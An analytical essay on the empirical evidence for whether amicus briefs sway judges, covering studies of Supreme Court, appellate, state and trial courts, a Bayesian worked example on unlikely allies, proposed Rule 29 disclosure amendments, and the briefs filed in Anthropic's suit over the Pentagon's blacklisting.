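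Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues illustrate the idea with *Knox v. SEIU*, a 2012 case about union fees. Two briefs supported the union, and one, from the Pacific Legal Foundation and two allied groups, supported the workers who objected to the fees. That brief urged the Court to go further than the workers had asked, and five justices did. But they were conservative justices ruling on union fees, and they may already have been inclined to rule that way.

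Their measure of standing produces some odd rankings. The top five groups of the 1950s include Chanel and two other perfume houses, and the top five of the 1930s are all railroads. The five scores within each decade are identical, probably because the firms signed the same large joint brief. A high score can therefore mean that a group was once part of a big coalition rather than that it has a good reputation with the justices.

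Black's results for the appeals courts point the other way. In cases from 2003 to 2010, the quantity of information that amici supplied mattered more than the type of group supplying it. The two findings can both be true, since the Supreme Court's clerks have to choose what to read closely, while an appeals panel usually has few amicus briefs. For AI disputes, which usually reach an appeals court long before the Supreme Court, Black studied the more relevant court. (There is also some evidence that a brief counts for more when its author's position is an unexpected one, which applies to coalitions of rivals.)

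All these studies cover a period when the Supreme Court received fewer amicus briefs. Mann and Fronk (2021), in *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making*, counted about 4,500 filings in 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms, or nearly 12 a case. Cases with one brief on one side and none on the other are now rare. Legalytics' *Curating Amicus Coalitions* found that in the 2022 to 2024 terms the side with more briefs won more often, but mainly in cases that drew many briefs in total. This fits poorly with the bottom row of Kearney and Merrill's table. The newer figures are closer to present conditions, but they are raw win rates, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the older regression.

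### Whose words reach the opinion

A brief can shape an opinion without changing who wins. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the ACLU asked the Court to bar police from questioning suspects in custody without a lawyer. The justices chose a milder rule, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights. But Kearney and Merrill point out that Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion drew heavily on the argument and authorities in the ACLU's brief. A study that counts only wins and losses would miss most of this influence.

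Researchers measure such borrowing with plagiarism-detection software, which converts a brief and an opinion to plain text and searches for runs of identical words that meet a minimum length, such as six words. The program then divides the total number of matching words by the length of the document. If a 5,000-word opinion shares 100 words with a brief in such runs, the overlap is 2 percent. With a minimum of six, the program will count stock phrases like "the judgment of the Court of Appeals", but with a much higher minimum it will miss copying by a clerk who changes every tenth word.

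Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner applied this method in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (2015). They found that majority opinions borrow more from briefs that are well argued or that repeat what appears in other documents in the case. The amount borrowed also depended on who filed the brief.

Morgan Hazelton and Rachael Hinkle studied more than 25,000 briefs from parties and amici between 1984 and 2015 for their 2022 book, *Persuading the Supreme Court*, according to CM Law Library Blog's *This Just In*. They also interviewed clerks and lawyers. University at Buffalo's *What influences the Supreme Court?* (2022) reports their findings that reasoning from amicus briefs appears in decisions and that justices borrow more from experienced lawyers in their opinions. Kearney and Merrill had seen a similar pattern in who won, but they had only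 120 suitable cases and the result was not statistically significant.

Comparing the wording of briefs and opinions avoids part of the selection problem. Briefs filed in the same case involve the same facts, law and justices, so the strength of the case can't explain why an opinion uses wording from one brief and not another. The quality of the lawyers still can, since a well-funded group may pick both an experienced lawyer and a promising argument. Borrowed wording also doesn't prove that a justice would otherwise have voted differently.

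Judges and clerks say they want new material from amicus briefs, but the Supreme Court seems to favor arguments that repeat the parties' briefs. Spriggs and Wahlbeck's *Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court* (1997) found that the Court was much less likely to adopt arguments from amicus briefs that offered only points missing from the parties' briefs. Yet the seventy former Supreme Court clerks interviewed for Lynch's *Best Friends?* (2004) said new material was central to a brief's usefulness. They gave most briefs at least a quick skim and found many of them poorly written and uninformative.

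The clerks' account is probably the better guide to what helps, despite the weaknesses of memory and self-report. The parties normally raise the arguments most likely to decide a case, and a brief that repeats them will match the opinion whether or not anyone read it. A new argument is unlikely to succeed, partly because of the rule that courts decide the questions the parties raise. New arguments can therefore have a low rate of adoption and still be the ones that matter when they succeed. Text-matching would also do badly with a case like *Trump v. Illinois*, since a court can take up a suggested question and answer it in its own words.

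Citations of amicus briefs are easier to count but less useful as evidence of influence. Kearney and Merrill found 427 opinions that cited a single amicus brief and in which they could tell whether the side it supported had won. The cited briefs were on the winning side about as often as amicus briefs in general. A contributor to SCOTUSblog has collected 103 briefs by scholars that the Court cited between the 2015–16 and 2024–25 terms, and says some may only have provided academic backing for conclusions the justices had already reached.

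### Appeals courts, state courts and trial courts

Disputes over AI safeguards start in lower courts, where friend-of-the-court briefs are fewer and much less studied than at the Supreme Court. *Friends of the Circuits* (Collins and Martinek, 2010) used a statistical model to study these briefs in the federal appeals courts. Briefs supporting the side that brought the appeal made it more likely to succeed, while briefs supporting the other side had no measurable effect.

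This is roughly the reverse of Kearney and Merrill's pattern, in which the respondent gained more. The difference makes sense if briefs give more help to the side that usually loses, which is the appellant in the appeals courts and the respondent at the Supreme Court. But selection could produce the same result, because the appeals that attract a brief are unusual. *Amici curiae in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* found that groups prefer cases that are better vehicles for policy, and an appeal with a real chance of changing the law is a better vehicle than a hopeless one.

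Appeals court briefs may also matter after the ruling. Black found that litigants were more likely to petition the Supreme Court when amici had taken part in the appeal. A group that backs the losing side may therefore help keep the dispute alive, although here too the groups may have chosen the litigants most determined to continue.

Two years after the matched-pair study, Songer and Ashlyn Kuersten used a similar design to study cases from 1983 to 1990 in the supreme courts of Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina, and also compared simple success rates and ran a regression. All three methods linked amicus support to winning more often, by up to 30 percent. Songer had found no such link at the US Supreme Court using much the same matching, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the results. Parties in state courts may have weaker lawyers, which would leave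 amici more to add. However, three southern states in the 1980s are a narrow sample, and crude matching leaves room for selection effects in any court.

ProMarket's *The Robust Impact of Judicial Lobbying on the Development of Business Law* (2024) describes newer work on state courts. The researchers collected briefs from business cases in New York, California, Delaware, Texas and Nevada between 2005 and 2022. They had to do this by hand because state courts have no searchable system for finding briefs. Lobby groups had filed 67 percent of the briefs, and courts often ruled as these groups wanted. A high success rate is weak evidence of influence by itself, because lobby groups with good lawyers can be expected to choose favorable cases, as in the worked example.

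Simard's *An Empirical Study of Amici Curiae in Federal Court* surveyed federal judges, who rated amicus briefs as most helpful when they offered legal arguments that the parties had left out. The judges also valued hearing from people whose direct interests the case would affect. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues report, citing Simard, that appellate judges respond more to amici they regard as prestigious. Such surveys record what judges believe about their own reading, so they are a good guide to what to put in a brief but poor evidence of whether it changes the result.

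Amicus briefs are rare in federal trial courts. They appear in about 0.1 percent of civil cases, or roughly 300 a year, according to a law firm's count published in Mondaq's *Tips for District Court Amicus Brief Success*. "Friendly Gatekeepers", a forthcoming article by Claudia De Palma and Karen Lindell, examines twenty years of trial court dockets and 558 briefs from cases that began in 2019. Filing rates have risen in cases that could have broad effects, according to Temple Law. The briefs appear most often in administrative law cases and when a party asks for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic's San Francisco suit fits both descriptions, though it drew an unusually large number of amici.

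De Palma and Lindell measured who takes part and what the briefs do, but they didn't test whether the briefs change rulings. The large studies of outcomes all concern appellate courts, where judges mostly review a finished record. Outsiders' facts are more useful to a trial judge deciding on an injunction, so briefs could influence trial judges more than the Supreme Court studies suggest. They could also make little difference, because a judge who has to rule in two weeks may not have time to consider them.

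Trial courts may offer a better test than the Supreme Court does. De Palma and Lindell found that some judges reject amicus briefs as attempts to bring in new facts, while others accept them for various reasons. Most federal trial courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so a researcher could compare similar cases assigned to judges who usually accept briefs with those assigned to judges who usually refuse them. The comparison would be imperfect because a judge who refuses a brief has often already seen it attached to the request, and judges who welcome amici may differ from the others in ways that also affect their rulings. But which cases got a brief would depend in large part on chance instead of on the amici, which is not true of the existing studies.

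## Whether unlikely allies persuade more

The studies of who wins mostly count briefs or rank the groups that file them. A judge can also consider whether a group is on the side it would normally take. The judge learns little when a company that resells Claude supports Anthropic in court, because a reseller would probably do that anyway. A competitor that could win Anthropic's contracts has a reason to stay quiet, so its support looks like better evidence. Lawyers rely on this idea when they assemble cross-interest coalitions, whose members usually disagree or compete but take the same side on one question.

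### How much a brief should change a judge's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the idea exact. One way to write it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the brief = odds before the brief × (chance of the brief if the claim is true ÷ chance of the brief if the claim is false)

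The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that blacklisting an AI company would seriously harm other military suppliers, so the odds are 1. An ally of the company would file a brief asserting the harm 90 percent of the time if the harm were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not. A rival would file such a brief 40 percent of the time if the harm were real and 5 percent of the time if it were not.

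| What the judge sees | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Ratio | New belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ally's brief | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| One rival's brief | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Ten allies' briefs, each decided on independently | 35% | 11% | 3.25 | 76% |
| Ten allies' briefs arranged by one organizer | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |

The rival's brief is such strong evidence because the rival would hardly ever file it if the claim were false. In this example, it would take 18 independent briefs from allies to outweigh one from a rival. If a rival filed 5 percent of the time whether or not the claim was true, its brief would give the judge no evidence about the claim, however hostile the rival was.

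The last row assumes that all ten allies sign whenever the organizer asks. A reader then learns from their signatures only that the organizer decided to ask, which is about as informative as one ally's decision to file. Real coalitions fall between the last two rows, because members sometimes refuse.

A judge also learns from a missing brief. If the ally does not file, the judge's belief falls to 33 percent, but if the rival does not file, it falls only to 39 percent. A company therefore needs its usual supporters to file even though their briefs add little.

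The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out much of this logic in a 1985 article on why a sensible decision maker might consult a biased adviser. An adviser who recommends the option he was expected to oppose is probably saving the decision maker from "a relatively large error". In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that people can communicate more reliably when they want similar things. Keith Krehbiel applied this kind of reasoning to Congress in his 1991 book *Information and Legislative Organization*, arguing that specialists from opposite sides of an issue are more informative together than specialists from one side. If they agree, neither side's bias can easily explain it.

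Judges have no table of filing rates, so they have to guess from a group's reputation. They may also misjudge who counts as a rival. Microsoft competes with Anthropic in AI but is also its business partner, so its brief in the San Francisco case belongs somewhere between the first two rows.

### What the court studies found

The main study of whether unlikely allies persuade judges more is *Friends You Can Trust*, by Lucia Manzi and Matthew Hall. They studied 9,851 votes by Supreme Court justices in the 1991 to 2002 terms. They labeled each interest group that signed an amicus brief as liberal or conservative, based on its general mission rather than the side it took in the case. Corporations and trade associations counted as conservative, and unions and bar associations as liberal. A signature was "unexpected" if a conservative group supported the liberal outcome or a liberal group supported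 the conservative one. The statistical model controlled for each justice's ideology, the direction of the lower court's ruling and the position of the Solicitor General.

Signatures from expected allies had no overall link to how the justices voted. Five signatures from unexpected allies of the liberal side were associated with a rise in the chance of a liberal vote from about 45 to 55 percent. The Solicitor General's support was associated with a larger increase than those five signatures combined.

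The link appeared only among justices who shared the group's outlook. When conservative groups supported a liberal outcome, conservative justices were more likely to vote for it, but liberal justices' votes did not change. Likewise, when liberal groups supported a conservative outcome, only liberal justices were more likely to vote for it. This fits Calvert's account of the adviser who recommends against his own bias, because a justice already trusts a like-minded group and notices when it departs from its usual position. When liberal groups supported a liberal outcome, conservative justices were less likely to vote for it. Before a conservative judge, a company that the president calls left-wing would therefore gain most from the support of conservative groups.

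Manzi and Hall admit that groups and justices may be reacting to the same features of a case. They reply that expected signatures should then track votes as well, and those from conservative groups did not. This only partly answers the objection, because some shared reactions would produce much the same pattern as persuasion. For example, if the prosecution has gone unusually far, a business group may support a criminal defendant, and a conservative justice may vote for the defendant for the same reason without paying any attention to the group.

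The study also counts groups as "unexpected" allies when they act in their own interest. In the average case, 1.09 of the 2.87 signatures from conservative groups were on the liberal side, which is far too many for these groups to have been acting against their interests. The US Chamber of Commerce usually opposes the rights of criminal defendants, but it may support a defendant that is a business. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union were unlikely allies in opposing police searches prompted by an anonymous tip about a gun, but the rifle association was protecting gun owners. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), gay rights groups and evangelical Christians both defended parents against a state law on visits to children, each with their own families in mind.

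The evidence is weaker still for coalitions that are mixed as a whole. Manzi and Hall found that ideologically mixed groups of filers had no effect of their own. *Amicus Coalition Heterogeneity and Signaling Credibility in Supreme Court Agenda Setting* (Goelzhauser and Vouvalis, 2015) did find an effect at an earlier stage, when the Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear. The Court was more likely to take a case on a state's petition when the other states supporting that petition had more varied preferences.

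The kinds of cases that attract bipartisan support could explain that result. Republican and Democratic states tend to join forces when a ruling affects the powers of every state government, and the Court has good reason to hear such a case whoever supports it. A coalition's ideological mix also seems to help less once the Court has agreed to hear a case. In state amicus briefs from 1960 to 2013, coalitions drawn from more regions of the country had better odds of getting the result they wanted, but ideologically mixed coalitions did not.

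These null results do not refute the theory, which gives weight to the surprising member of a coalition and very little to the others. If the theory is right, a judge should learn about as much from one surprising group filing alone as from that group filing with nine predictable ones. Still, the evidence is thin. It comes entirely from the Supreme Court, Manzi and Hall's data stop in 2002, and neither they nor Goelzhauser and Vouvalis tested what happens when a company supports a direct competitor. Nobody has run a comparable test on trial judges or on appeals panels like the one that heard Anthropic's case in Washington.

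### Support that somebody arranged or paid for

Parties' lawyers often recruit amici, so a judge may see an unlikely ally only because a lawyer went looking for one. Suppose the company in the example asks twenty rivals for a brief and needs only one to agree. If each rival decides independently at the rates in the table, at least one will agree 64 percent of the time even if the claim is false, and almost always if it is true. A judge who knew about the twenty requests, and knew only that at least one rival had agreed, should raise her confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 61 percent. She would raise it to 89 percent if she assumed that the one rival had come forward unprompted.

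Paying a rival to file has a similar effect. If payment made the rival 30 percentage points more likely to file whether or not the claim was true, it would file 70 percent of the time when the claim was true and 35 percent when it was false. The brief would then raise the judge's confidence in the claim only to 67 percent. Recruitment and payment weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it, because a rival can still refuse to sign something it knows is false.

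Rule 29 requires an amicus in a federal appeals court to disclose any help a party gave with its brief. The amicus must also name anyone else who gave money for the brief, except its own members and lawyers. The rule does not cover donations to a group's general budget.

An amended Rule 29 would have gone a little further, but it did not take effect on December 1, 2026. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' boldest proposal would have made private groups ask the court's permission to file any amicus brief, even when the parties consent. According to *Some FRAP 29 Amendments Move Forward* (2025), the committee received more than 400 comment letters, and lawyers who usually represent plaintiffs joined those who usually represent defendants in opposing the change. The committee dropped it. The unlikely alliance apparently worked, although both groups file amicus briefs and so shared an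 interest in keeping the process easy.

The Judicial Conference sent the remaining amendments to the Supreme Court in September 2025. Eid reports that the Conference's Executive Committee then raised concerns about the plan to make groups name new members who fund a brief, and that the rule-writers withdrew the whole package in March 2026. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent Congress only one change to the appellate rules, an amended form. Under the usual timetable, a revised Rule 29 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court both adopt it.

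Besides the disclosure of a party's ownership or control, the version that the committee approved in April 2026 would require an amicus to:

- describe its history, experience and interests, and explain how its perspective will help the court;
- give the date it was created, if that was less than twelve months earlier;

- name anyone who gave more than $100 for the brief, unless that person is a member or the group's lawyer.

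If the amicus hides a party's involvement and the party knows it, the party would have to tell the court. The $100 threshold loosens the current rule, which covers gifts of any size. The committee wanted to make it easier for groups to crowdfund briefs.

The exemption for members leaves a loophole, because a donor can join a group and pay for its brief on the same day. The committee knew this but kept the exemption, partly because a group speaks for its members and partly because small groups often have to collect money for each brief. Without the exemption, small groups would have to name their donors, while large groups with a general legal budget would not. The committee also worried about discouraging contributors, a concern that echoes a 1958 Supreme Court ruling against Alabama's demand for the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights group.

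The committee had already voted down a broader disclosure requirement in April 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*. It would have made an amicus disclose if a party or its lawyers had supplied at least a quarter of the group's annual revenue. It was the only one of these proposals aimed at groups that depend on a party's money but take none of it for a particular brief.

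*It's a Trap! A (Likely Unconstitutional) Solution in Search of a Problem* (Smith and Lucas 2025), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that courts should not ask for any of this, because judges should decide cases on the merits and nobody's identity should matter. That is largely right for a purely legal argument, because a judge can check the reasoning and the cases cited. But a judge usually can't check a company's account of its own costs, or a group's report of what its members have experienced, in the same way. There would also be no point in recruiting unlikely allies if identity did not matter. A coalition that advertises its diversity is asking the judge to consider who signed, so it is reasonable for the judge to ask about its funding.

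### FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute

Three groups worked together in the San Francisco case: the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which works on civil liberties and technology; and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They had filed in support of Anthropic in March 2026. The signers of their June brief (FIRE, 2026) also included Chamber of Progress, a tech-industry coalition, and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The signers described themselves as "ideologically diverse".

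They argued that the Constitution bars the government from forcing Anthropic to change its decisions about what Claude will and will not do, because those decisions are a form of expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. They also argued that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. As evidence of the motive, they cited Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "ideological whims" and the memo in which Michael criticized the company for arguing with the department in public. They described how the military could use a language model to combine the location, social media and browsing data it buys from companies and learn a person's politics, religion or medical conditions.

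On the retaliation claim, these groups are closer to the allies in the worked example than to the rival. FIRE, EFF and Cato all exist partly to resist government power over speech, and each would probably have objected to this kind of punishment even if Anthropic's case had been fairly weak. The method in *Friends You Can Trust* would probably count Cato as a conservative group sending an unexpected signal, but a judge who knows Cato would not be surprised. Cato led 320 amicus briefs at the Supreme Court in the 2017 to 2025 terms, more than any other private filer, according to the *Friends of the Court* tally on the website Supreme Court Report (not Collins's article of the same name).

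The five signers also used one law firm, Perkins Coie, and filed one brief, so their agreement should count as little more than one independent opinion. Joint filing saves the judge time, but it hides how strongly each group would have argued alone. The brief does not state who funded it, and the federal rules for trial courts do not require it to.

President Trump had called Anthropic "radical" and "woke", so a judge might suspect that only the company's political friends objected to its treatment. Cato's signature weakens that suspicion, because Cato is a libertarian group that often sides with conservatives on taxes and regulation. The signature is little evidence of whether the Pentagon had a sound security reason.

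The argument that Claude's design is protected speech deserves more caution, because it is in the interest of the whole AI industry. If courts accepted it, companies could use it to keep safeguards that the government dislikes, and also to resist laws that require safeguards. FIRE and its co-signers quote a law professor's observation that making AI companies train their models on particular principles could count as compelled speech. For Chamber of Progress, this is close to the opposite of a signal against interest. (The signers do give a link to a list of its partners, which lets a judge see whose interests those are.)

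Support from groups that distrusted Anthropic would have been a better test of whether unlikely allies persuade more. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other organizations filed a brief, but they supported neither side. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, the groups accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of "already jointly committing war crimes".

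### The App Association and Apple

In its *Motion of ACT* (2026), the trade group ACT | The App Association asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief on behalf of small software developers. The group said little about Anthropic's two restrictions and focused on the confusion the ban caused for firms that write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One example was a two-person startup that sells logistics software to a large military contractor and used Claude Code to write its tests. Another was a developer whose product includes more than 800 pieces of free, publicly available code and who can't find out which of their authors used Claude. The group argued that such firms might have to keep separate versions of their work for different customers.

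The group did not mention Apple. Lima-Strong and Hendrix call it an "Apple-linked trade group" and note reports that Apple is quietly its main funder. The group told the court that only it and its lawyers had contributed money intended to fund the brief. This can be true even if Apple pays most of the group's running costs, because Rule 29 covers only money meant for the brief.

The amended rule would not have changed this, since it also excludes general funding. Even the quarter-of-revenue test that the committee rejected would not have applied, because it covered only money from a party to the case, and Apple was not a party.

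The brief has some value despite Apple's money. A judge can see without trusting anyone that code written with Claude looks like other code, so a contractor can't easily promise that its product contains none. But ACT | The App Association attributed its examples to discussions with members it did not name, so a judge has to take its word for how common the problem is. To justify a separate brief in the D.C. Circuit, the group's lawyer certified that no other brief before the court addressed the perspective of small technology firms. A judge might have read that certificate differently if Apple's name had appeared beside it.

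## What retired officers and AI researchers add

Some amici know more than the judge about the work at the center of a case. In the Anthropic litigation, former service secretaries and retired officers told the courts that the blacklist would hurt the armed forces. Researchers at OpenAI and Google said that Anthropic was right about the limits of current AI. Both groups contradicted a department that judges usually believe.

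### Why a judge might listen to former commanders

Federal judges usually defer to the armed forces on military questions, and *Goldman v. Weinberger* (1986) shows how far that deference can extend. The Air Force had barred Simcha Goldman, an officer and ordained rabbi, from wearing a yarmulke indoors while in uniform. Goldman pointed to expert testimony that religious exceptions would raise morale. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 and called the experts' opinion "quite beside the point" because military officials were responsible for the dress code. Congress changed the rule by statute the next year.

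On that approach, a retired general's disagreement with the secretary of defense would not matter. Judges defer partly because the Constitution leaves control of the armed forces to Congress and the president, and a retired general has no more of that authority than anyone else. But judges also say they defer because they lack the knowledge to evaluate military decisions. A former commander has that knowledge and can help a judge see whether an official's explanation makes sense.

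Former commanders also know how the Pentagon normally vets a supplier or identifies a threat, so they can point out when officials skipped the usual steps. If the government warns that a court order would endanger troops, they can explain how the government's own action might do so. Their main weakness is that they no longer see current intelligence. Their briefs are also unsworn, while serving officers can give sworn statements, as Navy officers did in *Winter*.

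### The officers' brief in *Grutter*

The best-known brief by retired officers comes from *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003). Barbara Grutter, a white applicant whom the University of Michigan's law school had rejected, challenged its practice of considering race in admissions. The school had to show a compelling interest in having a diverse class. Julius Becton, a retired Army lieutenant general, and 28 others filed the brief in support of the university. Most were retired senior officers, including three former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

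The signers wrote mainly about the military and said little about law schools. They recalled that in the Vietnam War an overwhelmingly white officer corps had led enlisted ranks with many Black soldiers, and that racial conflict had damaged discipline and fighting ability. Most officers came from the service academies or from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students at civilian universities. The signers argued that neither could produce a highly qualified and racially diverse officer corps without giving some consideration to race in admissions, so a ban on doing so would weaken national security.

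Justice O'Connor, writing for a majority of five, quoted these claims and agreed with the signers that it took "only a small step" to conclude that other selective institutions must also be diverse. That step is larger than it sounds, because soldiers have to trust officers who may order them into danger, and it isn't obvious that lawyers and their clients depend on the same kind of trust. Nobody had cross-examined the signers about Vietnam or about their claim that no race-neutral method would work.

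The retired officers also faced no opposition from the serving military. The Bush administration asked the Court to rule against the university but gave no military reason. When a justice asked whether the academies' own admissions programs were illegal, Solicitor General Theodore Olson said the government had not examined them. The signers were defending the academies' existing practice, so a justice who wanted to defer to the military could agree with them without overruling the serving military. The former officials who supported Anthropic were in a much harder position because they were disputing a formal finding by the sitting secretary.

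The military argument had less effect in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Former military leaders again supported the universities, and the Biden administration told the Court that the military academies needed race-conscious admissions. This time Veterans for Fairness and Merit, a group that included retired generals and admirals, filed on the other side. The Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In a footnote, Chief Justice Roberts left open whether the academies could consider race, because no academy was a party and because of the "potentially distinct interests" they may present. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that civilian universities also matter to national security.

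The organization that had sued Harvard then sued the military academies. In December 2024, after a trial, a federal judge in Maryland upheld the Naval Academy's policy, deferring to the military's judgment that it needed a diverse officer corps. The Trump administration ended the policy a few months later. Retired officers can strengthen a position the Pentagon already holds, but they can't stop a new secretary from abandoning it, and a judge who defers to the military will then defer to the new position.

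### Effects on the public and the risk to neutrality

Retired officers may also influence a dispute through public opinion. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), the political scientists James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp ran survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews. Some respondents learned that senior military leaders supported a possible operation abroad, and others learned that the leaders opposed it. The leaders' opposition reduced support for the operation by more than their approval increased it. Republicans responded most, although the president at the time was a Democrat.

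If the same pattern held for retired officers, they would be useful allies against a Republican administration, especially when objecting to something. But the respondents heard about military leaders' views on the use of force, and a retired admiral's opinion of a software contract may carry much less weight. The experiments also did not test judges.

Some former commanders think retired officers should stay out of political disputes. After retired generals spoke at both parties' conventions in 2016, Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the military was "not a political prize". Many people don't distinguish between retired and serving officers, so partisan statements by retired ones can make the military look partisan. Presidents might then choose commanders for loyalty, and troops might wonder about the politics of the people giving them orders. The public's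 trust in officers probably depends on their reputation for neutrality, so each political statement may make the next one less persuasive.

Defenders of the briefs can reply that a court filing differs from a convention speech because the signers commit themselves to a written argument about one decision, which the government can answer and the judge can reject. If former commanders stayed silent, judges would hear about military needs only from the officials whose conduct is under review. This reply is persuasive when the signers write about readiness or procurement, which they know from experience, but weaker when they write about an official's motives.

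Frequent filing also makes the reply less convincing. In 2025, former Army and Navy secretaries and retired four-star officers filed a brief in a case about using the National Guard in domestic law enforcement. A judge who sees similar groups repeatedly oppose the same administration may start to treat them as its political opponents.

### The former officials' brief for Anthropic

Twenty-two former senior officials signed the San Francisco brief, Newsday reported. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force; Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina; and Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director.

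They accused the Pentagon's leadership of using national security powers for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership". They said the government weakens a military grounded in the rule of law when it acts without a legal basis. They also argued that the designation threatened the Pentagon's partnerships with technology companies, which could leave service members with worse equipment. They warned that "sudden uncertainty" about a tool embedded in many military platforms could disrupt planning and put troops at risk in current operations. They did not mention the war with Iran, which had begun the day after Hegseth announced the blacklist.

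The signers' strongest point is about partnerships. Service secretaries oversee the buying of equipment, so the signers had good reason to know what makes a company willing to work with the military. The harm they described also came from punishing Anthropic, not from replacing it. Their warning about uncertainty is weaker because everyone agreed that the Pentagon could lawfully stop using Claude, and doing so would have disrupted planning by itself. The signers had no special knowledge about motives, and Judge Lin could read Hegseth's posts as well as they could.

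Nobody signed in support of Anthropic on behalf of a veterans' organization, and the D.C. Circuit docket lists no such organization among the amici. News reports described the signers as retired military leaders, but they included former service secretaries, who are civilian appointees and need not have served. Veterans' groups do sometimes join these coalitions. In another D.C. Circuit appeal that April, lawyers from Protect Democracy (2026) represented the Vet Voice Foundation together with former service secretaries and retired officers. The Anthropic signers had held jobs that few other people have, but they could speak only for themselves and not report the experiences of a membership, as a veterans' group can.

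The coalition appears to have differed slightly between the two courts. In March the D.C. Circuit's docket named "Former Service Secretaries and Retired Senior Military Officers", but in April it named only the secretaries. The change may be a clerk's or lawyer's shorthand, since a notice in May used the longer name again. If the officers did leave, the brief lost the signers who had commanded troops. Former national security officials filed a separate brief in the D.C. Circuit, as did former defense secretary Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology.

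No former commander filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The government's only amicus was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. A judge should not read much into the absence of former commanders, because the Pentagon can explain military needs itself and has little reason to recruit retired officers to repeat what it says.

### The brief by OpenAI and Google employees

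The employees' brief came from people who worked for two of Anthropic's main competitors. Their best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

The best figure for the number of people who signed the brief Judge Lin considered is 37. She had the document in front of her, and her March order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refers to 37 people working on AI technology. *Tech giants and ex military leaders support Anthropic's legal challenge* (Desmarais) also gives 37 but describes the signers as former employees. They were current employees, as the title of their D.C. Circuit filing confirms. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) gives "more than 30", which is consistent with 37. Lima-Strong and Hendrix wrote "nearly 50" on March 23, three days before the order.

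The 37 OpenAI and Google employees signed in a personal capacity, so a judge could not conclude that either company supported Anthropic. They were also volunteers and a tiny share of the two companies' staff, too few to show that most AI researchers supported it. Nearly 900 employees had already signed an open letter in favor of the same two limits, so it was unsurprising that some of them went further. Dean's signature probably means more than most, because a senior executive has more to lose by taking on the government. But Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, so he was not simply helping a rival.

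The signers made claims about three subjects, and they were not equally expert in all of them.

#### Autonomous weapons

The signers wrote that the best available AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". People who build AI models know a good deal about how the models fail, particularly in situations unlike those in their training data. But few engineers at OpenAI or Google are likely to have tested a weapon in combat conditions, and the Pentagon could say that it knew more about such testing.

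The government was treating Anthropic's refusal as a sign that the company might sabotage military systems. If engineers at competing companies sincerely shared Anthropic's concern, the refusal looks much more like an ordinary professional judgment. Their signatures are evidence that they did, and that evidence bears on the legal question even if the signers turn out to be wrong about targeting.

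#### Mass surveillance

The signers also wrote that AI systems "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance". AI researchers can explain what a model could learn about a person by combining many sources of data. They have no special authority on whether the government should be allowed to do this, which is a question for voters and lawmakers.

According to *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (Zeff, 2026), the workers tried to connect the policy question to the case by arguing that developers' own restrictions are an important safeguard where public law is missing. This explains why a responsible company might insist on such restrictions, but the Pentagon can easily reply that Congress, rather than a supplier, should fill gaps in the law.

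#### Open debate

The signers' third claim was that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" about the risks and benefits of AI. To prove retaliation in the federal courts of California, a company must show, among other things, that the government's action would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. Researchers who might censor themselves are good witnesses on that question because they are describing their own working lives. The test doesn't require that anyone actually fall silent, so the claim can hold even though 37 of them had just spoken out publicly.

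The signers' account was less necessary on this point than they might have expected, because the government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech. The account could still help a judge weigh the public interest.

### Filing the same arguments again

Both groups filed again after their first briefs. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists the length of each brief that amici filed in March, when Anthropic was seeking an emergency halt to the designation, and in April, when the court was preparing to hear the full case.

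| Amici in the D.C. Circuit | Words in March | Words in April |
|---|---|---|
| Former service secretaries and retired officers | 3,755 | 3,776 |
| Employees of OpenAI and Google | 3,282 | 3,282 |
| Former senior national security officials | 6,132 | 6,490 |
| 149 former judges and the Democracy Defenders Fund | 4,224 | 5,592 |

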